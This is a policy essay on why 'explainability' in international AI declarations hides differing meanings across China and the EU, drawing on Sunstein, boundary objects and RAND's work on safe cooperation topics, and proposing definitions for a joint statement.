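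Sunstein is most interested in agreement on particular outcomes. People can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense and that it applies to a driver called Jones, without sharing a theory of punishment. In the international texts on explainability, by contrast, the parties endorse a principle without settling any particular case. Sunstein recognises this kind of agreement too. People who all believe that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion, and legislators have set up regulatory agencies by agreeing only that rules should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety". He points out that the people who later decide what such words mean were often not parties to the agreement.

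Vague wording can work well within one legal system. The GDPR left "meaningful information" undefined, and the Court of Justice interpreted it for the whole EU seven years after the law took effect. No court has this role for the Bletchley Declaration or the UN resolution. Chinese regulators will interpret *kejieshixing* and European judges will interpret "explanation", and neither has to consider the other's interpretation. Vague wording is therefore harder to defend in an international statement than in a statute.

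*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how lawyers who disagree about an abstraction can discuss something more specific instead. Two delegations that could not agree on what explainability means could ask what explanation the bank owes the shopkeeper, and then what evidence would show that a model is not deceiving its testers.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Stix and Maas hoped to bring together people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about far more advanced systems. This division is rather like the one between explaining decisions and studying models' internals. For example, both groups could support restraint in publishing research that is easy to misuse, the first because they worry about criminals today and the second because they worry about future AI.

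They recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and action is urgent. The disagreement about explainability does not obviously meet the first condition. Much of it would come to light in an afternoon if each delegation brought one explanation it considered adequate. Because it is so easy to ask what counts as an adequate explanation, avoiding that question is harder to excuse than avoiding one about the meaning of justice.

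Stix and Maas also acknowledge drawbacks. Such an agreement is a stopgap, and it may break down without warning because nobody has examined its limits. It could also end a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. The worst outcome, in their view, is settling on a vague principle such as responsible AI development, which hides the disagreement without producing any policy. A certification scheme with named safety tests would avoid this, but "improve explainability" is much closer to the vague principle.

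### Misunderstanding in the other direction

Researchers based in Britain and China take a more hopeful view in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), which draws on a 2019 workshop with participants from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. The paper argues that misunderstandings account for more of the mistrust between cultures, relative to fundamental disagreements, than people often suppose. It also notes that claims about how Eastern and Western values differ often lack empirical evidence. The similar demands of the Beijing and European courts fit this view.

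Some misunderstandings make people seem further apart than they are, whereas a false consensus makes them seem closer. Translating key documents, publishing in several languages and exchanging researchers are suitable remedies for both problems. A bilingual edition with a short note each time *kejieshixing* ("explainability" or "interpretability") appeared would prevent some mistakes with little effort.

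ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also think that practical agreement is sometimes possible despite disagreement on abstract values. On explainability, governments already agree in the abstract but not in practice. The researchers do not want one set of rules for everything, however, and they consider international agreement particularly important when a system developed in one region is used in another. This helpfully limits the task, because China and the EU need to agree on something if a Chinese company sells a credit model to an Austrian bank, but not on the letters that their own banks send to their own customers.

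### A file that everyone can use

Sociologists of science offer another defence of ambiguity. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a 1989 article by Star and Griesemer, introduced the term "boundary object" in a study of amateurs and professionals who worked together at a zoology museum in Berkeley. A boundary object is something that several groups use in their own ways but still recognise as the same thing. It has to be "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites".

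"Explainability" is clearly open to flexible interpretation, but a boundary object needs more than that. *Boundary Objects*, an online introduction to the idea, says that cooperation at the museum also depended on common standards. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star (2010) complained that people who borrowed the concept concentrated on flexible interpretation, which was only one of its three parts. The other two were the way people organise their information and work, and the movement between a loose common version of the object and more precise local versions. A word in a declaration lacks these other two parts unless people develop them.

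A standard case file would be a better boundary object than the word. Standardized forms are one of Star and Griesemer's four types of boundary object. For the shopkeeper's loan, the file could contain her application, the version of the model, the score, the pass mark, the bank's letter and the results of any interventions in the network. A judge could read the letter, an inspector could compare the data with the bank's records, and researchers could repeat the interventions. All three could be sure that they were discussing the same refusal.

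### When ambiguity stops helping

Vague wording is most useful while the next step requires little commitment. Two governments can put explainability on an agenda, invite experts and exchange documents before they know exactly what they mean by the term. A ministry that would hesitate to discuss the internals of its companies' best models may still send someone to a meeting on explainable AI, where attendees can find out what the others want.

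The shared wording causes trouble once somebody has to pay, accept a certificate or give access to a model. Suppose China and the EU agreed to recognise each other's explainability assessments. A Chinese supplier could then offer an Austrian bank a model with a certificate based on a thorough description of its data and main factors. If the bank refused a customer and she went to court, she would ask for the principles applied to her, and the certificate would not help. The supplier might suspect protectionism and the bank a careless assessment, although both governments had kept to the agreement.

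Failing at this stage does more harm than failing to agree at the start, because people have already spent money and each side now has a reason to distrust the other. The vague word can remain in the invitation, but the parties should define it before they share a budget, recognise certificates or open up a model. Setting a deadline for the definition in the original statement would help, since nobody gains much politically by revisiting it after the signing ceremony.

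### How one label hides different risks

Officials also have to decide what they can safely share with a rival, and a broad label makes this harder. A letter telling the shopkeeper that her business is too new would not help anybody build a better model, but mechanistic findings sometimes do help. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, says that discoveries in mechanistic interpretability have "in a few cases" inspired changes to the basic design of AI systems. The resulting systems were more efficient but no safer. This would matter to American officials because efficient designs are especially valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy the most advanced chips.

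RAND does not identify the cases. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) is slightly more specific. It says that interpretability work done for safety reasons seems to have contributed to longer context, which lets a model take in more text at once, and it cites a paper on a model design called Hyena Hierarchy. Its list of lower-risk technical topics for unofficial talks includes detecting anomalous behaviour and keeping AI systems safe when they interact, but not interpretability.

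This evidence shows that the risk exists, but not that it is large. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same things eventually, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter. Its commentary also predates Alibaba's release of interpretability tools for its own models, so a full assessment would have to include what American researchers might learn from Chinese ones. Guest and Williams expect discussion of safety research that is already public to add little risk. A seminar on published circuits therefore poses a much smaller risk than an exchange of unpublished findings about a leading model.

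If all of this is called explainability, officials could approve risky exchanges or block harmless ones. An official who is thinking of customer letters might approve an "explainability exchange" in which engineers discuss the internals of an unreleased model. Another, who has read that interpretability research can improve capabilities, might block a harmless meeting on how banks write to the people they refuse. Blocking that meeting would be especially wasteful, because RAND recommends non-technical subjects as the safer way to begin. RAND suggests that the United States could learn from China's experience with incident reporting, and the same may be true of public notices and filings.

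Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine these risks more systematically. They ask whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor. They find verification and protocols more suitable for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They do not assess interpretability, although Fazl Barez, who led the interpretability survey discussed earlier, is a co-author. Their paper is therefore not evidence that interpretability is either safe or unsafe to share.

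Their questions still help to separate the activities that the label combines. Applied roughly to explanations, two of them give these answers:

| What the parties share | Could it improve AI capabilities? | Could it expose secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample letters to refused customers | Hardly | Only the rules that the letters describe |
| Blank filing forms | Hardly | No |
| Completed filings | A little | Yes, including data sources |
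| A protocol for testing explanations | A little | Not if the parties use open models |
| Published interpretability methods | Possibly, but anyone can already use them | No |
| Unpublished findings about a leading model | Possibly | Yes, perhaps including its design |
| Access to a leading model's activations | Possibly | Yes |

Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish confirming a claim about a system from discovering something new about it. If a company claims that a certain component applies a penalty, outside researchers can verify the claim by switching that component off. Searching the whole model for a hidden objective is discovery, and those searching may learn things that the model's owner did not intend to share. It is therefore easier for rivals to start by testing explanations than by searching for unknown mechanisms. The two activities overlap, however, since some verification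 methods can also uncover properties that nobody knew about.

The Open Skies Treaty, one of their historical examples, suggests a way to limit access. It let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Governments could similarly agree in advance which activations inspectors may examine on a company's own computers. The governments would have to trust the inspection software, which a rival might have tampered with. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the code for joint verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws in it.

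### Wording for a joint statement

A joint statement could avoid most of these problems by using a separate term for each thing to be explained, instead of "explainability" alone, and by stating who each explanation is for and how to test it. This would also make translation easier. The Chinese text could use 对具体决定的说明 ("explanation of a specific decision") and 对模型内部计算的研究 ("research on a model's internal computation"), so readers wouldn't have to work out which sense of *kejieshixing* the drafters meant.

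Governments would be more likely to accept such a text if it left their own laws alone. They could put the numbers in a technical annex, for example how many of 100 sampled decisions must change as an explanation predicts, and revise them as methods improve. The main text could read:

> (1) A "decision explanation" is an account, given to the person affected, of the facts, rules and human choices that led to a decision about them. It is adequate if recipients in a sample can correctly say what they could change or contest, and an independent body with access to the system finds that changing the stated facts or rules alters the decision as predicted in the agreed share of cases. (2) A "service description" is an account, given to the competent authority, of an AI service's purpose, data, general rules and known limits. It is adequate if the authority finds that it matches the provider's records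 and the service's behaviour in tests. (3) A "mechanistic finding" is a claim, given to researchers and evaluators with suitable access, that a particular computation inside a model causes a particular behaviour. It is adequate if a second team records its predictions, changes the relevant values inside the same model and obtains the predicted results in the agreed share of cases. Failure to find a mechanism does not prove that the model lacks it. (4) The participants will compare their tests on models whose weights are public, and will publish the results in Chinese and English within 12 months. Each participant will decide which explanations its own law requires. Any exchange of unpublished findings, and any access to other models, will require a separate agreement.
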